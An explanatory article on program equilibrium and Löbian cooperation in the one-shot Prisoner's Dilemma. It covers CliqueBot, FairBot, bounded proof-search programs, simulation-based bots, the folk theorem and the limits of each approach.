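# Criticisms and practical limits of program equilibrium and Löbian cooperation

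## How is reading each other's code supposed to make programs cooperate?

Program equilibrium is a game theory concept for games in which people submit computer programs to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before choosing a move. In this setting, two self-interested players can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary game theory predicts that both defect. One way to do this is Löbian cooperation, in which each program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. The name comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic.

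In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) had in mind software agents that act for their users on the Internet. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) apply the idea to institutions, such as companies that can read one another's bylaws. Much of the disagreement is about whether real programs and players would meet the conditions the mathematics requires.

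### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better by one point either way, so it strictly dominates cooperation. Column faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

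Anatol Rapoport countered in the 1960s that two perfectly rational players in identical positions will reach the same decision, so each should cooperate and expect the other to do the same. But nothing in the game ties one player's choice to the other's. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, set aside the questions of free will and backwards causation that this raises, and replaced the people with programs that each receive the other's code as data. Just before his paper went to print, he discovered that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Tennenholtz later generalized the setting.

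In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and outputs an action. If Row submits P and Column submits Q, Row's action is run(P, Q), the output of P after reading Q, and Column's is run(Q, P). The table above gives the payoffs. Every permitted program must stop and output an action, which Tennenholtz guaranteed by using a language without loops. A program equilibrium is a pair (P, Q) in which neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

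This small change blocks the dominance argument, which compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. In the program game, only Column's *program* stays fixed when Row considers a switch. Column's action may change, because the program reads whatever Row submits.

### CliqueBot

McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all arrived at essentially the same program, which later authors call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and defects otherwise.

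Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. If Row submits any other program, Column's CliqueBot detects that the text differs from its own and defects, so Row gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. The same holds for Column, so the pair is a program equilibrium. It produces mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium of the original game. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

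Howard wrote such a program in two parts, a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. This avoids storing a complete copy of the program inside itself, which would require a copy of the copy, and so on. The instructions check that the opponent's first part matches the quoted text and that the rest is that text in quotation marks. His version is 37 lines of BASIC. He also imagined a tournament in which five programs that always defect and five that recognise themselves each play every other program once. With the payoffs above, each defector would finish with 0 points and each self-recogniser with 8.

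If one player types an extra space, the texts differ and both programs defect. Howard himself recognized that a population of such programs would split into types that cooperate internally but defect against each other over minute differences. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Filan another example in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programs follow the same rule, but they defect against each other because their texts differ.

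Players who can talk beforehand could agree on a text, or on a list of acceptable texts, but then the people, rather than the programs, have decided who is trustworthy. It would be better to compare what the programs do. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) considers a test for sameness of behaviour, but notes that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation contains another simulation and neither program ever stops.

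### FairBot and Löb's theorem

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses proof instead. Its program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proof has to be in a fixed proof system, a set of axioms and rules. The paper uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can express claims about programs because numbers can encode both program texts and proofs.

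FairBot has no limit on the length of the proof it searches for. This makes it an idealisation, because a computer searching through all proofs could never finish and report that none exists. Barasz and colleagues therefore prove their results about formulas of arithmetic and leave running programs for later.

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a proof of that cooperation exists, and defects against a program that always defects, because no such proof exists (as long as the axioms prove only truths). It is less clear what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, so it seems that one would need to finish each proof before starting the other. Mutual cooperation would be consistent with both programs' code, but mutual defection also appears to be.

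Critch and colleagues put a version of the question, with a limit on proof length, to around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% expected the proof search to fail and the program to defect.

Löb's theorem shows why they were wrong. If a system proves "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it also proves the statement. A consistent system therefore can't prove that sentence about every statement, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. If it did, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which the statement is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

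Two FairBots meet the condition because of how their code works. Let p be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. By the code of FairBot-1, if the system proves that FairBot-2 cooperates, then FairBot-1 cooperates. By the code of FairBot-2, if the system proves that FairBot-1 cooperates, then FairBot-2 cooperates.
2. Suppose that p is provable. A proof that both cooperate yields, with a line or so added, a proof that FairBot-1 cooperates and a proof that FairBot-2 cooperates.
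3. By line 1, both programs then cooperate, so p is true.
4. Lines 1 to 3 rely only on the code and on elementary facts about proofs, all of which the system can handle. So the system itself proves "if p is provable, then p".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves p.

So there is a proof that both cooperate, and both do. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. *AI cooperation in practice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an even simpler puzzle in which a program searches all proofs up to some huge size, returns 1 if it finds a proof that it returns 1, and otherwise returns 0. By the same kind of argument, it returns 1 if the size limit is large enough.

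Line 5 may still seem to produce the proof from nothing, and the way Löb's theorem is proved helps explain what happened to the regress. In this case, the proof uses a standard method from logic for constructing self-referential sentences to build a sentence S that amounts to "if S is provable, then both FairBots cooperate".

Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two gives a proof of p, so p is true by line 4 above. This shows that if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate, which is what S means. The system has therefore proved S, and p follows. Nobody has to write out "a proof that there is a proof that there is a proof", because a single finite sentence stands in for the whole chain.

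A mirror-image argument for mutual defection fails at line 1, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, but its code has no rule for acting on a proof of defection.

The argument also works when the two programs' texts differ. Two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, and they can even use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues require only that the two systems share a core strong enough to carry out the Löb argument and to show that anything the core proves is also provable in both systems.

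FairBot can't be exploited if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, so with a sound system the opponent does cooperate, and FairBot never gets −1. For the same reason, a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. To earn more than 2, a player would need a program that defects while the other player's FairBot cooperates, and no program can do that.

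Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault and designed a variant, PrudentBot, that also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and itself.

### DUPOC, CUPOD and the bounded theorem

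A program that searches for proofs needs a limit on its search to be sure of stopping. Critch and colleagues define DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which defects unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the opponent cooperates with it. They also define CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", which cooperates unless it finds a proof within the same limit that the opponent defects against it.

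DUPOC(10) defects even against a program that always cooperates, because its proof budget of ten characters is too small to prove anything about a program. The original Löb's theorem doesn't help, however large the budget, because it guarantees that a proof exists but not that the proof fits within the budget.

Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to statements p(k) that mention the budget k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". Suppose the system proves that, for all k beyond some point, a proof of p(k) in at most k characters would make p(k) true. Then the system also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. DUPOC meets the theorem's condition because its code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof. Two DUPOC(k) programs therefore cooperate for every large enough k.

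The proof can fit inside the budget partly because one general proof covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k to its length, and the number of digits grows far more slowly than k. The theorem in this form does not specify how large k must be, so it leaves open how much computation the search would take in practice.

Because its proof system is sound, DUPOC(k), like FairBot, never cooperates with an opponent that defects, however small its budget. A pair of DUPOC(k) programs with a large enough budget is therefore also a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) derives the cooperation result again for one fully specified proof system and formalises it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

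### What the argument assumes

The case for cooperation between two such programs uses five assumptions:

- The code that each program reads is the code that its opponent runs.
- The proof system can prove how that code will behave.
- Each program can afford the search that finds the proof.
- The two programs' proof systems fit together, so that the Löb argument goes through in both.
- Both players aim at the same outcome when they choose what to submit, even though other pairs of programs, including two that always defect, are equilibria as well.

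## Can one program prove what another will do?

No program can determine, for every possible opponent, whether that opponent will cooperate with it. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to properties that depend on what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Cooperates when given my code" is a property of this kind.

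No algorithm can always recognise which programs will cooperate. For any program M, we can write an opponent that runs M and then cooperates. This opponent cooperates exactly when M stops, so an algorithm that could always recognise cooperators could also tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The program game avoids this problem because every permitted program must stop, so Row's program could run Column's to see what it does, if it had enough time. Suppose Row's program contains a routine that correctly predicts every permitted program. Column could copy the routine into a program that uses it to predict its own action and then does the opposite. The prediction would then be wrong, so the routine can be reliable only if it takes too long for Column's program to run. The question is therefore decidable under a time limit, but a reliable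 predictor needs more time than the programs it predicts, and two programs can't each have more time than the other.

DUPOC(k) cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise, so it doesn't need to predict every program. Rice's theorem allows this because it only rules out a method that works for all programs. Many individual programs may still be easy to analyse.

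But DUPOC(k) defects against some programs that would cooperate with it. Suppose Column submits a program that always cooperates, with code so tangled that the shortest proof of its cooperation is longer than k characters. DUPOC(k) finds no proof and defects, so Row gets 3 and Column gets −1. If Column had written the same behaviour in one legible line, each would have got 2. Critch and colleagues count this as a merit of DUPOC, because it rewards people for writing cooperative programs that others can check. However, if Column's program is a tangled version of DUPOC, neither program finds a proof and both players get 0 instead of 2.

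### Obfuscation

A player might deliberately obfuscate its program, rewriting it so that it behaves as before but is hard to understand. This can't make DUPOC cooperate with a defector, because a sound proof system can't prove a false statement. It can only lengthen the proofs that exist, which may make DUPOC defect where it would have cooperated.

CUPOD has the opposite weakness, because it cooperates when its search fails. Critch and colleagues test it against a program that always defects, using two limits on proof length. CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets −1, because no proof of defection fits into ten characters. CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects, so both players get 0. This proof is short enough that a hardworking undergraduate could probably write it out by hand, whereas a billion characters would fill about 200,000 pages. But the opponent's author could obfuscate the defector until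 the shortest proof of its defection exceeds a billion characters, and CUPOD(10⁹) would then cooperate and get −1 too.

Checks that look only at a program's text are even easier to fool. Oesterheld told Filan about a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. Filan took part in a later tournament, where entrants had to write short JavaScript programs that faced disqualification if they ran for too long. Many entries cooperated if they found a string that stood for a promise to cooperate. Filan thought this didn't quite make sense but was better than nothing for a program that couldn't do much computation.

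In 2001, Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved that no method can obfuscate every program so well that someone reading the code learns nothing more than they could by running it. A weaker goal is indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and compute the same function. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

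DUPOC's exhaustive search is inefficient, so these results don't limit it directly. They matter more for the faster searches that a practical version would need. Even then, an obfuscated program can still be run, and if it always cooperates and stops quickly, a record of the run is a proof of cooperation that may fit within the budget. An obfuscated DUPOC is harder, because running it means running its entire proof search, and the shortcut from Löb's theorem requires establishing from the code which rule the program follows.

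### The cost of searching for a proof

In Critch and colleagues' version, DUPOC(k) goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each one is a proof. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Even an alphabet of only two symbols gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings of 300 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

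They reply that the Löb argument doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs first try the known proof of their mutual cooperation, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. This is safe because each program checks the suggested proof and rejects it if it is wrong. As with CliqueBot, the players need a prior agreement, but they agree on where to look and don't have to submit the same text. However, the details of the proof depend on how each player wrote their program, so a ready-made proof may not fit an unfamiliar opponent.

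For such opponents, Critch and colleagues suggest the heuristic searches that people already use in proof assistants such as HOL and Coq. They challenge others to build DUPOC this way, run it against a copy of itself on a retail computer, and then find out how far the two implementations could differ. They conjecture that the two programs would stop and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call the search computationally impractical. Instead of meeting the challenge, they prove what the programs would do without running them.

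In theory, at least, the programs can differ a good deal. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that two different programs with different proof-search budgets cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold. The result requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof within its budget that the other cooperates. Each budget must also include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code.

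### Running the opponent instead

Oesterheld proposed a program, ε-grounded FairBot, that simulates its opponent instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each run may start another, but every run has a chance ε of ending the chain. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. On average this takes about 1/ε nested runs, or 100 if ε is 0.01.

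ε-grounded simulation takes very little computation compared with an exhaustive proof search. Filan still found it wasteful, because a smaller ε means more rounds of simulation for the same result, while the length of a Löbian proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld largely agreed, but suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the intermediate runs. Critch and colleagues argue that proof search can be more efficient if it tries the right statements first. Which method needs less computation therefore depends on how much each program's author can guess about the opponent.

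ε-grounded FairBot also handles the tangled cooperator better than DUPOC does. It runs the program and copies its cooperation, so both players get 2. In exchange, it is slightly exploitable. With ε at 0.01, it cooperates 1% of the time against a program that always defects, which gives it −0.01 on average and the defector 0.03. The defector's author could have had 2 by submitting a cooperative program, so a pair of ε-grounded FairBots is still a program equilibrium. With these payoffs, that remains true for any ε above 0 and up to 2/3.

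A player who relies on simulation can also cooperate with one who relies on proof. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows this for FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot:

1. If there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, by FairBot's code.
2. If FairBot cooperates, then ε-grounded FairBot cooperates too, either because of the initial ε chance or because it copies FairBot.
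3. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. The proof system can establish this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

This doesn't eliminate the computation needed for proof search. If the opponent is DUPOC(k), ε-grounded FairBot has to run DUPOC's search as well 99% of the time.

### Different proof systems

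Two FairBots with different proof systems still cooperate if the systems share a strong enough core. A small change to the Löb argument shows why. Suppose FairBot-1 searches for proofs in system A and FairBot-2 searches in system B. Both systems contain the core, and this is provable in the core. Let p again be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose the core proves p. Then A proves that FairBot-2 cooperates, and B proves that FairBot-1 cooperates.
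2. By their code, both FairBots then cooperate, so p is true.
3. The core can carry out this reasoning itself, because it can prove that A and B contain it. So the core proves "if the core proves p, then p".
4. By Löb's theorem, the core proves p.
5. A and B therefore prove p as well, and both FairBots cooperate.

The two systems can even contradict each other. Barasz and colleagues give the example of two FairBots that both use Peano arithmetic, one with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other with the added axiom that it is inconsistent. The two programs cooperate because Peano arithmetic serves as the core.

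Without a shared core, a proof in one system no longer guarantees a proof in the other, and line 1 fails. For example, if B is too weak to prove anything about FairBot-1, FairBot-2 defects. There is then no proof that FairBot-2 cooperates, so FairBot-1 defects too and both players get 0. The core must also be able to prove that A and B both contain it. If it can't, line 3 fails and Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

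An unsound system creates a different risk. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding an axiom that says Peano arithmetic is inconsistent makes an unsound system. If an opponent cooperates when Peano arithmetic proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise, the unsound system proves that the opponent cooperates. The opponent actually defects, so a FairBot that relies on this system gets −1.

That opponent is an idealisation, because its search has no limit. Programs that are certain to stop are less dangerous, because a record of such a program's run proves what it does. A system that includes basic arithmetic can then prove the opposite only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a FairBot that used one would cooperate with every defector.

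### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot requires two proofs, each in a different proof system. It searches Peano arithmetic for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It then searches PA+1, a stronger system that adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, for a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the false claim that this program cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. A PrudentBot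 that used Peano arithmetic for both proofs would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

ε-grounded FairBot needs a further adjustment, because it sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. Oesterheld changes PrudentBot's second test so that the opponent must defect with at least some minimum probability. If ε is 0.01, a minimum of 99% lets the two programs cooperate, but with a minimum of 99.5% PrudentBot defects.

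Proofs about failed searches become harder still when programs have budgets. Duclaux and colleagues studied this in a Lean formalisation of about 159,000 lines. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, and Lean checked every theorem. About 96,000 of the lines concern one fact behind the bounded version of Löb's theorem, which is that when a short proof exists, the system can prove that it exists without this second proof becoming too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the second proof's length grows in proportion to the first's. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still enough for the theorem.

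One of their results settles what happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k). Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for large k. Critch and colleagues also pointed out that the two programs need not take opposite actions just because "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped in their code, since the words aren't swapped inside the proof checker.

Duclaux and colleagues repair the argument by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. One of its axioms states that one action is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the actions throughout any proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. So DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) must take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and −1. This holds for every k, so in this proof system, increasing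 both programs' budgets equally never protects CUPOD.

The formalisation also exposed an error in the earlier work. Critch and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they asked how it behaves against an unconditional cooperator, and they gave mutual cooperation as the answer. The program actually defects against every opponent once its budget is large enough. A proof that the program defects would also prove the quoted statement, because the "if" part would be false. The program would find that proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem it does defect. This is some evidence that players could misjudge even a program of a few lines that they had written themselves.

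Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that another program's search fails. Their example is a program that defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. Against DUPOC(k), its search fails, so it cooperates. DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove in at most k characters that the program will cooperate. If it can, both players get 2. If not, DUPOC's player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

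Proving that a search for proofs has failed can require a longer proof than any the search covered. One example is a program that looks for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, so the proved statement would be false. A sound system can't prove false statements, so the search fails and the program defects. It is therefore true that the program defects against its copy, but any proof of this must be longer than k characters.

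The nine open pairings are tied to what Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem. For any number n, their system can prove that no proof of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. As far as they know, it is an open question whether the system can prove this in about n symbols. The problem also affects PrudentBot. They built a version that uses a single budget and a single proof system for both of its searches. If the proofs of failure fit within the budget, this version cooperates with itself and with DUPOC. If they don't, it defects against both and everyone gets 0.

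## Which of the many possible equilibria would be played?

Even if the proofs exist and both players have enough computing power to find them, the players still have to choose which programs to submit. Mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that a program equilibrium can produce. Tennenholtz showed how many there are by proving what game theorists call a folk theorem.

### The folk theorem

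Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) state the theorem precisely in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and gives each player at least their minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if the players could get them on average by each choosing actions at random, independently of the others. A player's minimax payoff is the most they can get when the others act to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the best reply to a defector is to defect.

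The proof uses a more general CliqueBot. The players' programs contain a plan for how often each player cooperates. Each program checks whether the opponent's program has the expected text. If so, it plays its part in the plan. Otherwise, it holds the opponent to the minimax payoff. No player gains by switching programs, because the plan gives each player at least their minimax payoff.

The plan can give the players very unequal payoffs. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who cooperates 60% of the time and another who always cooperates. If Row is the 60% cooperator, Row gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and Column gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.8. Column would like to cooperate less, but Row's program would then defect every time and Column would get at most 0.

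With these payoffs, cooperating raises the other player's payoff by 3 and lowers the cooperator's own by 1. If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, Row gets 3q − p and Column gets 3p − q. Neither payoff is negative as long as neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other, and every such pair of probabilities is an equilibrium outcome. At one extreme, Row gets about 2.67 and Column gets nothing. In another equilibrium, both players cooperate 1% of the time and get 0.02 each.

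Suppose that Row submits the program for the plan that gives Row 2.4, while Column submits the program for the mirror-image plan. Neither program's text is the one the other checks for, so both programs punish and both players get 0. Either player could have got 0.8 by submitting the other's favoured program, but they choose at the same time, and if both switch, the texts still don't match. There is also an equilibrium in which each player randomises, submitting their favoured program three quarters of the time. The programs then fail to match 62.5% of the time and each player averages 0.6, less than the 0.8 they would get from the plan they like less.

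Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about the folk theorem because it allows so many bad outcomes as well as good ones, though game theorists often see it as good news. Filan added that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to coordinate on one. Oesterheld said, however, that a compromise may be easier to find if the programs share a source of random numbers, because the possible payoffs then form a connected region instead of a few separate points.

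Ordinary game theory has a similar gap, since the definition of a Nash equilibrium explains why no player leaves it but not how the players reached it. Critch and colleagues argue that players who can talk enough to settle on an ordinary equilibrium could often use the same conversation to reveal their programs. By that argument, program equilibrium often needs no more communication than ordinary equilibrium, but the players would still have to bargain over which equilibrium to play.

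### Löb's theorem can also produce defection

Löb's theorem can lead to bad equilibria as well as good ones. Critch and colleagues show that two CUPODs, which cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, both defect if their budget is large enough. The argument mirrors the one for two DUPOCs, which cooperate with each other. A short enough proof that both programs defect would make them both defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

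Both players get 0, which is worse than they would do with less computation. With a budget of ten characters, no proof would fit, so both programs would cooperate and each player would get 2.

As Oesterheld explained to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in this argument. If two programs each output label A when they prove that the other outputs A, both will output A, whatever A stands for. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first switch from a policy of cooperating until they can predict defection to one of cooperating once they can predict cooperation.

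A pair of CUPODs is not a program equilibrium. Against CUPOD, a program that always cooperates gets 2 and DUPOC gets 3, so a well-informed player would submit something else. But Löb's theorem also supports equilibria with low payoffs. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.6, two such programs each cooperate 60% of the time and get 1.2. A player who switched to cooperating more often would lower their own payoff without making the opponent cooperate more, and if they switched to cooperating less often, the opponent would always defect.

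Proof-based programs can also fail to cooperate when each player's plan favors that player. Suppose each program cooperates 60% of the time if it can prove that the other always cooperates, and otherwise defects. Neither program ever cooperates more than 60% of the time, so neither proof exists and both players get 0. Proofs help programs cooperate when people write the same rule in different ways, but here the players disagree about the split.

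### Falling back on a second-best outcome

One remedy would be a program that tries for the best outcome and, if that fails, settles for the next best. Critch and colleagues left the design of such a program as an open problem. They add a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. Their game has its own payoffs:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column encroaches |
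|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row encroaches** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Their proposed program, CDEBot, would cooperate if it found a proof of mutual cooperation. If it found no such proof, it would defect if it found a proof of mutual defection. Otherwise, it would encroach. They want it to reach mutual cooperation with DUPOC and mutual defection with EUPOD, a program that encroaches unless it proves that its opponent defects.

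The second requirement causes the trouble because EUPOD defects only if it can prove that CDEBot defects, and CDEBot defects only after its search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails. EUPOD therefore has to prove that this search fails. The fact that EUPOD never cooperates isn't enough, because an inconsistent proof system would prove mutual cooperation anyway. The bounded PrudentBot faces the same obstacle, and nobody knows whether the required proof fits within the same budget. If it doesn't, both programs encroach and both players get 0 instead of 1.

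*Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum discussion of proof-based programs, suggests a way around such problems. If one proof search has a much larger budget than another, it can check every proof within the smaller budget and so prove that the smaller search fails. But the number of proofs to check grows exponentially with the smaller budget, and each further fallback would need another, far larger budget. The two players would also have to choose compatible budgets.

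### Simulation without shared randomness

Programs that simulate their opponents have a different limitation, which is that they cannot reach some equilibria in the folk theorem. ε-grounded FairBot runs one opponent and copies the result. In a three-player game, a program may need to run both of the others, and each of those runs may start two more. The average run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones, which is more than one when ε is below a half, so the runs multiply faster than they stop.

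Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, each program acts immediately. Otherwise, it deletes that number and runs all the programs, including itself, on the rest of the list. Because the programs share the list, every chain of runs stops at the same number. In effect, the programs play an imaginary repeated game, and the history is the same for all of them. If one player's program deviates in that history, the others can punish it together. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give every player more than their minimax payoff.

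If each program has a private list, each simulates a different history. Suppose Alice's program defects in 1% of runs and the other two programs each check one run. With a shared list, both catch her 1% of the time. With private lists, each still catches her 1% of the time, but both catch her only 0.01% of the time. If only a joint punishment would hurt Alice, she risks little by defecting. Real programs can check many runs, so Alice would have to choose her defections cleverly. Still, Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based method can reach every equilibrium in the folk theorem without shared randomness. They leave open exactly which equilibria such methods can reach.

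The problem disappears when each player's action changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, whatever the others do. In one example, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves, and player 1 can move 3 from either of them to the other. Everyone gets 6 if players 2 and 3 both give and player 1 moves nothing. If player 2 takes the 8, she gets 11. Player 1 can reduce this to 8 by moving 3 from her to player 3, and player 3 can reduce it further to 5 by taking 8 too. Deterring her takes both punishments, but each lowers her payoff by 3 whether or not the other happens, so the punishers don't need to coordinate.

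The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and −1 has this additive form, so private randomness is enough and the players again have too many equilibria. In other games, the players must agree on a shared source of random numbers and on the same ε to get the full result, and their programs must also punish anyone who uses private random numbers.

### Renegotiation

Players may not need to agree on an equilibrium if they can agree on what to do when their programs clash. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off, whichever programs they started with. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs such changes through renegotiation. Each program has a default and a rule that specifies better outcomes. If the defaults would produce a wasteful result and both rules specify the same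 improvement, the programs play that instead. Otherwise they play their defaults.

When the two 60% plans clash, both programs could name mutual cooperation as an improvement, and each player would get 2 instead of 0. But both programs have to name the same improvement. If Row's program names the 2.4 to 0.8 split and Column's names the reverse, each player still gets 0, which is no worse than before.

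The guarantee also takes the default programs as given, but renegotiation may change which defaults people choose. If every clash ends in 2 each, a player who insists on their own plan gets 2.4 when the other gives in and 2 when the other also insists. A player who gives in gets 2 when the other also gives in and 0.8 when the other insists. Both players should then insist, and both get 2. That is a good result overall, but a player who had expected the other to give in gets 2 instead of 2.4 and so has a reason to refuse the renegotiation clause.

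*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) defines safe Pareto improvements for players who replace the whole game with another one. It assumes that players would play two games with the same structure in corresponding ways. The new game is a safe improvement if each outcome is at least as good for everyone as the one it corresponds to, and at least one possible outcome is better. This avoids predicting which equilibrium the players would reach, but it depends on the assumption about how they play.

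### Giving programs less information

Oesterheld suggested to Filan that programs that get less information about each other might have fewer equilibria. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), a program receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are. It could, for example, cooperate when the number is small. Oesterheld said that some results show that only good equilibria arise this way.

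Restricting the programs' information to a number can't remove the bad equilibria of the original game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that each of them remains an equilibrium, because if one program ignores the number, the other gains nothing by using it. Mutual defection is therefore still an equilibrium. If the number carries no information, there are no new equilibria. Restricting information may remove many unequal plans, but it doesn't give players a reason to expect cooperation.

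### Evolutionary selection

Perhaps people would copy whichever programs do well, and the population would drift towards a good equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. They first listed the equilibria in which players may choose among these programs at random. There are 21 extreme equilibria, the corner points from which one can build all the others. They fall into three groups:

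| Number of extreme equilibria | Payoff to each player |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 0 |

In every equilibrium with a payoff of 2, both players choose DUPOC with probability at least 1/9. In one of these equilibria, each player cooperates unconditionally with probability 2/3 and chooses DUPOC with probability 1/3. A defector would get 3 against an unconditional cooperator and 0 against DUPOC, for an average of 2, so defecting gains nothing.

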